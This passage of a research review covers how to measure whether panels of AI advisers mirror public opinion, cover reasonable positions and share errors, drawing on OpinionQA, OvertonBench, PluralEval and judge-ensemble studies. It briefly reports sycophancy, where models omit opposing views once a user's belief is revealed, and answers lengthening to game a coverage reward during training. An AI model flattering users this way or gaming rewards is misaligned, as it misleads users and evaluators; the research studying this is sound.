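| A top priority | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Important, but not a top priority | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| A lower priority | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Should not be done | 0.96 | 2.38 |

Total variation barely distinguishes the last two panels, even though one favors spending a little more on education and the other favors no extra spending. Wasserstein distance distinguishes them clearly, but it assumes that the steps between options are equally large. It would be meaningless for positions A to E, because numbering them would impose an order they don't have.

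A small panel can't be expected to score zero on any of these measures. In the example, ten people drawn at random from the public would, by chance, have an average total variation distance of 0.23 from it. R's distance is smaller than this, and Q's is only moderately larger. Chance is an unlikely explanation for P, because ten random people would all choose A only about once in 10,000 draws. With 100 answers, the average distance due to chance falls to about 0.075, so reports should always give the number of answers alongside the score.

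### The first studies: OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 Pew polls into a test called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answers from the American public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. The researchers read the letter probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and scored each model's alignment with a population as

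alignment = average over questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible Wasserstein distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback, which is meant to bring models closer to what people want, often made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option, such as approval of President Biden. Judged only by its most likely answers, it would have looked like a good representative of Democrats, but Democrats disagreed with one another far more than its probabilities implied. Telling the models which group to speak for helped modestly, but every model still represented some groups better than others.

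In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and defined its similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's and the country's answer distributions, averaged over questions. The model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to opinion in the countries where people speak those languages.

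Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's on average, but the average can mislead. For example, about 31% of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. With the Russian prompt, it answered "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. A panel of personas built this way would have greatly understated how much Russians disagree on this question.

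### Knowing the split and reproducing it

The models in those studies are long out of date, and part of the poor match came from how the researchers read the answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a group's opinions from a model. They read its letter probabilities, had it write 30 simulated answers in a row, or asked it to state the percentages outright. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. These are the average total variation distances for three of the five models:

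| Method | Anthropic's Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the percentages | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Write 30 answers | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Letter probabilities | not tested | 0.550 | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, so the letter probabilities were worse than a guess made without reading the question. Even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would score 0.115 because of sampling error, which explains some but not all of the gap between the first two rows.

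A model can therefore estimate fairly well how opinion divides and still give answers that don't divide that way. A user who wants to know what the public thinks would do better to ask for percentages than to count advisers' votes, and better still to find a poll. On two of the three sets of questions, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, while people guessing the same groups' opinions scored 0.250. Meister and colleagues were not encouraged by this, because people's guesses about one another are no substitute for a survey.

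### Personas as survey respondents

Many researchers now try to reproduce a survey by giving a model one persona per respondent and adding up the answers. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) studied when personas bring a model's answers closer to the survey results. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. From each survey, they chose the ten questions on which respondents agreed most and the ten on which respondents agreed least, and described each persona using five of the respondent's other answers.

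Personas reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers, and they worked better on questions that divided people. Without personas, the models did better where most people agreed. The five answers most strongly correlated with the target question made better personas than the five that a language model picked as important. Selecting attributes this way requires real answers to the target question or a similar one, so it offers little help with a moral question that no survey has covered. The study did not compare these personas with ones built from randomly chosen attributes.

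Newer commercial models still make large errors. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked the models to predict each person's view on vaccine safety. Of the respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. The Wasserstein distances were 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.56 for Claude and 0.38 for Gemini 3 Flash. An ordinary statistical model given the same six facts scored 0.16, though it also learned from other respondents' answers.

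Huang and Lee then varied the prompt. On a second question, about trust in federal oversight of vaccine safety, writing the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude's agreement with individual respondents but worsened its match with the overall distribution. The other two models did not show this pattern. A prompt tuned on one model or measure therefore needs checking again on any other.

Models' answers often vary less than people's. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that included personality questionnaires and economic games. Among the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was only 53% to 70% of the human figure. Claude Opus 5 was at the bottom of that range, although it was the best of the 20 at predicting individuals. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% but ranked 18th at predicting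 individuals. These tasks are quite different from moral advice, but the results show that a model can match the spread of human answers well and predict individuals poorly, or the reverse.

Even a perfect match to the distribution of human opinion would not show that each persona answers as the person it describes would. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, note that shuffling the predicted answers among the respondents leaves the distribution unchanged while giving nearly everyone someone else's answers. In four datasets, models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average answer. In the dataset where the researchers varied persona length, longer personas helped a little, raising the figure from 2.2% with demographic facts to 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers.

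Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. Jo did this with a very small Llama model and cut its average Wasserstein distance on unseen OpinionQA questions from 0.22 to 0.13. A version trained on answers from a game show lost some of its ability to write creatively. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, training on people's answers raised the spread of a model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at telling individuals apart.

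### Survey answers and advice

People seldom ask an adviser multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary conversation, and later evidence is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' cultural leanings were stronger without fixed answer options, and another in which answers were fairly consistent with and without them.

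Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, compared six models' forced choices on 220 contested questions with the advice they gave. They first made each model choose between two opposing positions, then, in fresh conversations, presented it with a user who leaned one way and wanted help. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer looked almost identical as advisers, with both reaching no verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%. A survey-style test would have shown a large difference between the two models that a user asking for advice would hardly have noticed.

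Three other models, from OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, mostly followed the user's lean on policy. Their advice depended on who was asking, so no single set of shares could describe it. The study used language models as judges and only one prompt template per format. Every user expressed a lean, so the study can't show what these models would tell someone undecided.

For a panel of advisers, it is safer to collect free-form answers to realistic requests and sort them into the survey's options afterwards. Refusals and answers that reach no verdict each need their own category.

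### The pool and its members

A panel as a whole can match the public in very different ways. Suppose the public splits 60% to 40% on a yes-or-no question. In one panel of ten advisers, each adviser answers yes 60% of the time and no the rest of the time. In another, six advisers always answer yes and four always answer no.

| Total variation distance | Ten identical hedgers | Ten partisans |
|---|---|---|
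| Whole panel from the public | 0 | 0 |
| Each member from the public, on average | 0 | 0.48 |
| One member from another, on average | 0 | 0.53 |

The first panel is in effect one adviser asked ten times, while the second contains two firmly opposed camps. If each member answers only once, the two panels can produce the same answers. To tell them apart, an analyst has to question every member repeatedly, then report the distance from the distribution of human opinion for the pooled answers and for each member.

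The vaccine study shows how errors can cancel. On the five-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini's average prediction was 0.67 points too far towards agreement and Claude's was 0.56 points too far towards disagreement, while Gemini's was nearly right. Pooling the three would bring the average prediction within about 0.05 points of the respondents' average, even though two of them were badly wrong. The pool would still predict the neutral answer only 2% of the time, compared with 26% for the respondents, because all three models almost never gave it.

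A model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% prefer an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences would have a total variation distance of 0 from the whole population but 0.6 from each group. A persona panel meant to represent the young and the old could fail in this way without affecting the pooled score.

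### Should advisers mirror public opinion?

A panel that matches public opinion also neglects whatever the public neglects. If only 1% of people held position E, the ten-member panel closest to public opinion would leave it out. Raising a new consideration can also move a panel further from public opinion. A panel with four answers for A, three for B and one each for C, D and E is 0.05 from the public, the smallest distance possible with ten answers. If one of the A advisers instead raised a point that nobody in the survey had thought of, the distance would rise to 0.15, however good the point was. Finally, no poll can include the people most affected by the answer in this example, who will not be born for centuries.

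The case for mirroring is strongest when the user wants to know what people think. Jo gives the example of a Californian voter who wonders how a ballot measure will fare. Another argument is fairness. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model that favours some groups' opinions may promote dominant worldviews and make people's beliefs more alike. A survey at least gives developers a target other than their own opinions.

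Critics reply that the frequency of a moral view is no guide to its merit. Santurkar and colleagues said that matching a group could mean matching racist views, and they offered OpinionQA as a way to examine models rather than a score to maximise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts distribution matching for social simulation but cautions that it may amplify existing biases in moral settings. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects to the measure itself, arguing that pluralism requires value conflicts to stay visible while people deliberate, which no property of a model's overall distribution of answers can guarantee. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative in which an AI system follows standards suited to its social role and set through fair public deliberation.

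The objection is especially strong against a single adviser. If one model mirrored the public in the example, a person who asked it once would have a 10% chance of hearing only E and a 40% chance of hearing only A, and couldn't tell that the answer was a matter of luck. A panel avoids this by showing the split, but a user may then take four votes for A as four reasons to believe it. For advice, a large distance from public opinion is most useful for prompting a check of which positions the panel over-represents or leaves out, and there may be good reasons for either.

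## Measuring coverage of reasonable positions

Coverage measures only whether a panel leaves positions out. Omissions can put a panel far from public opinion, but so can giving a position too many or too few of the panel's answers.

### Coverage, weighted coverage and validity

Let W be the reference set and M the set of distinct positions in the panel's answers. Coverage is the share of W that also appears in M:

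coverage = |M ∩ W| / |W|

This counts every position equally, however many people hold it. Weighted coverage instead adds up the shares of the population that hold the covered positions, where wᵧ is the share that holds position y:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵧ, summed over every y in both M and W

A panel could reach full coverage by listing every position anyone can imagine. To guard against this, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the panel's positions that belong to the reference set:

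validity = |M ∩ W| / |M|

| | Positions covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel P | A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Panel Q | A, B | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Panel R | A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |

All three panels have a validity of 1 because they give only positions that some of the public hold. A panel with one answer for each of A to E, plus five answers for positions that nobody holds, would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5.

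Coverage depends on how finely the analyst divides the reference set. If the analyst splits A (pay a lot, within a cap) into two viewpoints with different reasons for the cap, the set has six entries. P's coverage is then 0.33 if its answers include both reasons and 0.17 if they include only one. Weighted coverage is steadier, since it stays at 0.40 as long as both reasons appear.

Coverage can never fall when a panel gains an answer, so, as with counts of viewpoints, comparisons need panels of equal size.

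### OvertonBench

The example gives the positions and their shares. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, a benchmark whose positions and shares were worked out from a large study of people.

1. The researchers chose 60 questions. Fifteen were political and came from Model Slant, a dataset about perceived bias in AI answers. The other 45 came from PRISM, a crowd-sourced collection, and included "Is piracy theft?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?"
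2. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to be representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of the questions in a few sentences.
3. Each person read eight models' answers to the same questions and rated how well each answer represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
4. Each person voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.
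5. An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for large online discussions, grouped people who voted alike. It chose the number of groups separately for each question, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
6. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is its coverage averaged over the questions.

This procedure avoids the weaknesses of embeddings and language-model labels because people themselves decide which statements they agree with and whether an answer represents their views. The groups also look meaningful, since members approved on average of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those they saw from outside it. But OvertonBench doesn't check validity, so including positions that nobody holds doesn't directly lower an answer's score.

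| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint per question | 0.169 | |
| Only the largest viewpoint on each question | | 0.524 |
| Gemma 3 27B, the lowest model | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| At least one of the eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The abstract rounds the models' range to 0.35–0.41. Every model covered more than one viewpoint per question on average, but seven of the eight had lower weighted coverage than answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question. On gun control, for example, o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, together held by 66% of participants, while the other seven models covered none. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. People who share a view may still disagree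 about whether an answer expresses it.

The pooled figure matters most to someone building a panel. Reading all eight answers would raise coverage from about 0.4 to 0.687, but 31% of viewpoints would still be missing. If each model covered each viewpoint independently with a probability of 0.39, the eight together would cover 98%. The actual figure falls between what two and three such models would cover. Some viewpoints are probably harder to represent than others, and some people seldom give high ratings, so this comparison overstates how similar the models are. Even so, the models clearly tend to miss the same viewpoints.

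The pooled figure could also be too high. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm allowed groups of one. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints but only 6.8% of participants. That is four people, so each of those viewpoints was held by one person. One generous rating is enough to cover such a viewpoint, and a pool of eight models has eight chances to get it.

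The ranking of models depended on the questions. o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions (0.358) but the second lowest on the others (0.395). DeepSeek V3 had the lowest coverage on the political questions (0.219) but the highest on the others (0.492). A developer could make either model look better by reporting only one set of questions.

These models were current in 2025, and most have since been replaced. A few newer models have scores, but those scores rely on an automated judge.

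### Coverage and political neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether more neutral answers cover more viewpoints, using slant scores from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who had asked people which of two answers favoured one party more. A score of 0 means neutral, and a negative score means people saw a lean towards the Democrats. All seven models in both studies had negative scores.

People tended to see models with higher coverage as more slanted. Coverage and slant scores had a correlation of −0.41, which is negative because all the slant scores are below zero and lower scores are further from neutral. o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and one of the strongest perceived slants.

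One possible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer offends nobody but represents few people. Another is that people who read several views notice the ones they dislike. But the evidence for any link is weak, because with seven models a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 36% of the time. The safer conclusion is only that a good neutrality score is not evidence of high coverage.

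### Replacing the participants with a judge

A study with 1,208 people is expensive to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, the model received what a participant had written and that person's ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were wrong by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70-point error from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

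The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between coverage scores based on human ratings and those based on the judge. To get it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. Seven of the eight models therefore kept their human ratings each time, which keeps the correlation high. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the disagreement is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human ratings but first on the judge's. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

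The human scores are close together, so small errors can easily change the order. A judge like this may be good enough to discard weak candidates, as the researchers recommend, but it is a poor basis for saying that one model covers more than another. The same caution applies to its scores for three newer models: 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Reference sets from Reddit and book reviews

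Researchers have also built reference sets from existing material. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used a fixed list of values for each of 3,132 situations and counted how many of them an answer reflected, using a model trained to detect entailment. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* measures coverage of the space that human responses occupy, without using a list.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference set from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conduct. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into atomic opinions, clusters them and summarises each cluster as one viewpoint. The model being tested then lists, in a single response, several opinions that people might hold, and a second model decides which Reddit viewpoints the list contains. PluralEval reports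 coverage as recall and validity as precision.

The most useful finding for a panel is that coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because models left out opposing views. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. If all the advisers on a panel did this, they would drop the same positions, and adding more such advisers might not bring those positions back. A user can reduce the risk by asking the question without hinting at an answer.

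In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that the matching model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs. Most of its errors came from accepting opinions on the same topic that differed subtly from the reference, which makes coverage look higher than it is. The researchers argue that comparisons between models still hold because this leniency affects all of them. The comparisons may not hold if some models write vaguer opinions than others, since vague opinions are easier to match.

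The Reddit threads have their own bias because the site's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. A reviewer also asked for evidence that people see high-scoring responses as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that raters would first need to know all the viewpoints in a thread. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own view.

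Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used reviews of 100 books from the book site Goodreads. They clustered the sentences of 1,000 reviews of each book into "aspects", such as remarks on the pace of the plot, then grouped whole reviews into five "perspectives" according to which aspects each review mentioned. Finally, they checked how many aspects and perspectives appeared in reviews written by models. The method shows how much coverage depends on what the analyst counts, although book reviews aren't moral advice.

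| | Aspects, plain prompt | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |

Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Of the three models, Gemini with personas had the highest coverage of aspects and the lowest coverage of perspectives. It mentioned nearly everything that human reviewers mention, but combined those points in much the same way each time. A panel of advisers could show the same pattern if every member mentioned cost, uncertainty, poverty and fairness but weighted them the same way.

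The perspective scores depend on the choice of five groups. They also depend more on which topics a reviewer mentions than on what the reviewer says about them, and at least one aspect cluster mixed praise with complaints. Anyone claiming 98% coverage therefore needs to specify whether they mean topics, arguments or positions.

### One long answer or several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They found that repeated samples were more alike after this training, but that much of the apparent loss of viewpoints came from removing poor content and combining information. The trained models wrote longer answers that contained what the earlier versions had spread over several samples.

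An analyst who measures only the variation between answers would miss this. Three imaginary panels, each with ten answers to the question about people centuries away, show the difference.

| Panel | Average coverage of one answer | Coverage of the panel | Gain from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: each answer gives one position | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Each answer discusses A, B, C and D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
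| Each answer discusses four positions, but not always the same four | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The second panel would score very low on any measure of variation between answers, but a reader would learn as much from one of its answers as from all ten of R's. The second panel's other nine answers would add nothing, so paying for them would be a waste. A report should therefore give the average coverage of a single answer as well as the coverage of the whole panel.

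Published scores also differ in what counts as one answer. OvertonBench scores an ordinary response to a question, while PluralEval scores a list of opinions. A model will usually cover more positions when asked for a list, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

Long answers are harder to score because they can mention a position without making the case for it. Nie and colleagues found that language models often misread concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it. A judge that makes this mistake could credit an answer with defending E (let the affected communities decide) when the answer raises E only to reject it. The analyst should decide beforehand whether a position needs a mention, a fair explanation or a supporting argument to count as covered. OvertonBench leaves that decision to the people who hold the position, which is probably its main advantage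 over automated matching.

### What each adviser adds

An adviser's contribution is the rise in coverage when it joins a panel S:

gain from adviser i = coverage(S with i) − coverage(S)

This depends on who is already on the panel. Suppose four advisers give long answers and join in the order shown.

| Adviser | Positions | Coverage alone | Gain in this order | Loss if removed | Average gain over all orders |
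|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Adviser 3 covers the most positions but adds no new ones, because the first two advisers have already raised them all. Adviser 4 covers only one position but is the only adviser whose removal would reduce coverage. The "loss if removed" column measures the effect of removing one adviser at a time, so the first three advisers all score zero even though removing all three would cut coverage from 0.8 to 0.2.

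The last column removes the effect of order by giving each adviser's Shapley value, a measure used in game theory to divide credit among members of a group. For coverage, the advisers who cover a position share its value equally, because each is equally likely to raise it first in a random order. Each position is worth 0.2 here. Three advisers cover A and two cover B, so adviser 1 gets 0.2/3 + 0.2/2 = 0.17. To get weighted values, the analyst replaces 0.2 with each position's share of the public.

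To build a small panel, the analyst can start with the adviser that has the highest coverage and keep adding whichever one increases the panel's coverage the most. In this example, the method selects adviser 3 and then adviser 4, which together cover as much as all four advisers.

OvertonBench has a real example of the same pattern on climate policy, where participants fell into four groups. DeepSeek R1 covered a viewpoint held by 5% of them, and o4-mini covered one held by 80%, so each has a coverage of 0.25 alone. Adding o4-mini to R1 raises coverage to 0.50 and weighted coverage from 0.05 to 0.85. Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3 instead would add nothing, because none of them covered any viewpoint on this question.

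Evaluators should average each adviser's gain in coverage over many questions, with several samples from each adviser, and test the final panel on questions not used to choose it. Otherwise, an adviser may be chosen because of one lucky answer. They should also compare a new adviser's gain with the gain from one more sample of an adviser already on the panel.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Every coverage score depends on which positions are included in the reference set. Sorensen and colleagues' definition includes an answer if there is suggestive evidence for it or if many people would agree with it. The studies above rely mostly on what people say, which is easier to collect than evidence. As a result, the reference set can include popular positions with little evidence and omit well-supported ones that few people have considered. One OvertonBench question is which conspiracy theory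 is likely to be true. Full coverage on that question would mean satisfying the believers in each theory, and it isn't obvious that a good adviser should do that.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend asking who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and what happened when those judges disagreed. The answers can change a panel's score considerably. If the analyst in the example admits only positions that at least 15% of the public hold, D (put today's poor first) and E drop out of the reference set. Although R's answers stay the same, its coverage rises from 0.8 to 1, and its validity falls from 1 to 0.75 because D is now outside the set.

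Rare positions cause the opposite problem. Suppose a more thorough survey finds five further positions, each held by 1% of the public, while the original five keep the same proportions among the remaining 95%. R's coverage halves to 0.4, but its weighted coverage falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. The unweighted score suits a user who wants to hear every serious consideration, but it gives a stray opinion as much importance as a major school of thought. Weighting reduces the effect of stray opinions, but it also makes R look nearly complete even though nobody on the panel raised the question of who should decide.

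Small surveys also miss many rare positions. A larger sample helps, and so does asking people who are likely to hold unusual views, such as members of affected communities or scholars who have written on the question. Their positions can form a second list with its own score, so that readers don't mistake those positions for a sample of public opinion.

Whatever the threshold, a report should name the positions the panel missed and give the share of people who hold each one. "R omits E, which 10% of people hold" is more useful than a coverage of 0.8 because readers can judge whether E matters for the decision.

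### Training models to raise coverage

Once coverage can be measured as a number, developers can train models to increase it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Most of the score came from the share of reference perspectives that an answer matched, which they measured with an embedding model they had trained for the purpose.

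The researchers had to prevent answers from gaining reward too easily in two ways. First, several sentences in an answer could match the same reference perspective, or one sentence could match several perspectives. The researchers therefore counted a match only when a sentence and a perspective were each other's closest match. Second, when they rewarded coverage without also rewarding distinct perspectives, answers kept getting longer during training. Adding a small reward for distinctness kept the length stable and raised the measured uniqueness of the perspectives from about 90% to 98%, with no loss of coverage.

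The researchers tested the models on new items from the dataset used for training and on the OvertonBench questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. In the table, "prompted" models received an explicit instruction to give several perspectives, while the trained models did not.

| Model | New items from the training dataset | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
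| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training raised both Qwen models' scores by more than 70% on the first test, but on the OvertonBench questions it raised them by only 10% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored lower than both trained models on the first test and higher than both on the OvertonBench questions. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to questions from another source, but much of it was specific to the kind of reference list used in training.

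That list came from a dataset of perspectives that a language model generated and people later reviewed. The researchers warn that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups. Reviewers can remove a bad perspective more easily than they can notice a missing one. If a list for the question about future people stopped at D, a model could earn the full coverage reward without mentioning E. Several advisers trained on the same list could then share that omission, and a test based on the list would not detect it. A panel of advisers trained this way needs a reference set from a different source, preferably one that people wrote without help from a model.

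## Testing whether advisers make the same mistakes

A reference set of positions can't show whether a panel has its facts right. If every member of panel R used the same wrong figure for the cost of sea walls, each in a different argument, a reader comparing positions A to D would have little reason to check the figure.

Questions with known answers can reveal whether advisers tend to make the same mistakes. The analyst marks each answer right or wrong, so differences in wording and argument don't affect the comparison. If two advisers err independently, the second is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the first got wrong than on the rest. If they are wrong together more often than independent errors would predict, something they have in common is probably responsible.

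### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two advisers answer 100 factual questions about sea levels, building costs and population, and each gets 80 right.

| | Second adviser right | Second adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser right | a = 72 | b = 8 |
| First adviser wrong | c = 8 | d = 12 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker's *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* studies ten statistics based on right and wrong answers, including the three below. N is the number of questions.

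- **Disagreement** is the share of questions that exactly one adviser gets right, (b + c)/N. Here it is 0.16.
- **Double-fault** is the share that both get wrong, d/N. Here it is 0.12.
- **Error correlation** is the degree to which the two are wrong on the same questions:

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The correlation between the two advisers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the advisers fail on exactly the same questions. Here it is (864 − 64)/1,600 = 0.5. Two independent advisers with the same accuracy would both be wrong on only four questions, and their disagreement would be 0.32.

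Double-fault depends on how often each adviser errs as well as on the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If the advisers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

double-fault = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Two advisers who are each wrong 5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8, have a double-fault of about 0.04, the same as two independent advisers who are each wrong 20% of the time. Someone who only wants to avoid shared mistakes could choose either pair, although the first looks far less diverse.

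### Effective votes

Effective votes convert the average error correlation of a panel into a number of independent voters. If k advisers' errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single adviser. For m independent advisers it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

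| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Limit as the panel grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

As a panel grows, its equivalent number of independent advisers approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between the advisers' errors. At a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand advisers are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that a large panel can still look convincing because its verdict is steadier than one member's, even when it is almost as biased. Averaging twelve evaluators removes most of their random noise, but if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

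### Nine judges and the independent-voting comparison

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges, meaning they labelled or graded text. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label served as the correct answer.

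Kohli also estimated how well the nine judges would have done if they had voted independently. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, then calculated how often each judge gave each label for each combination of difficulty level and correct answer. Kohli then simulated the vote on each item 10,000 times, drawing each judge's vote separately from those frequencies and taking the majority.

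| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent voting | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If they had voted independently, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the items where at least one dissented. Unanimity was therefore evidence of a correct answer, but much weaker evidence than if the judges had voted independently, in which case unanimous answers would have been right 99.98% of the time.

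Differences in question difficulty explain little of the result. Some questions are harder for everyone, so even independent judges' errors would correlate somewhat, but sorting by difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature barely affected the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More elaborate ways of combining the votes also helped little, with the best stable method closing at most 11% of the gap on any dataset.

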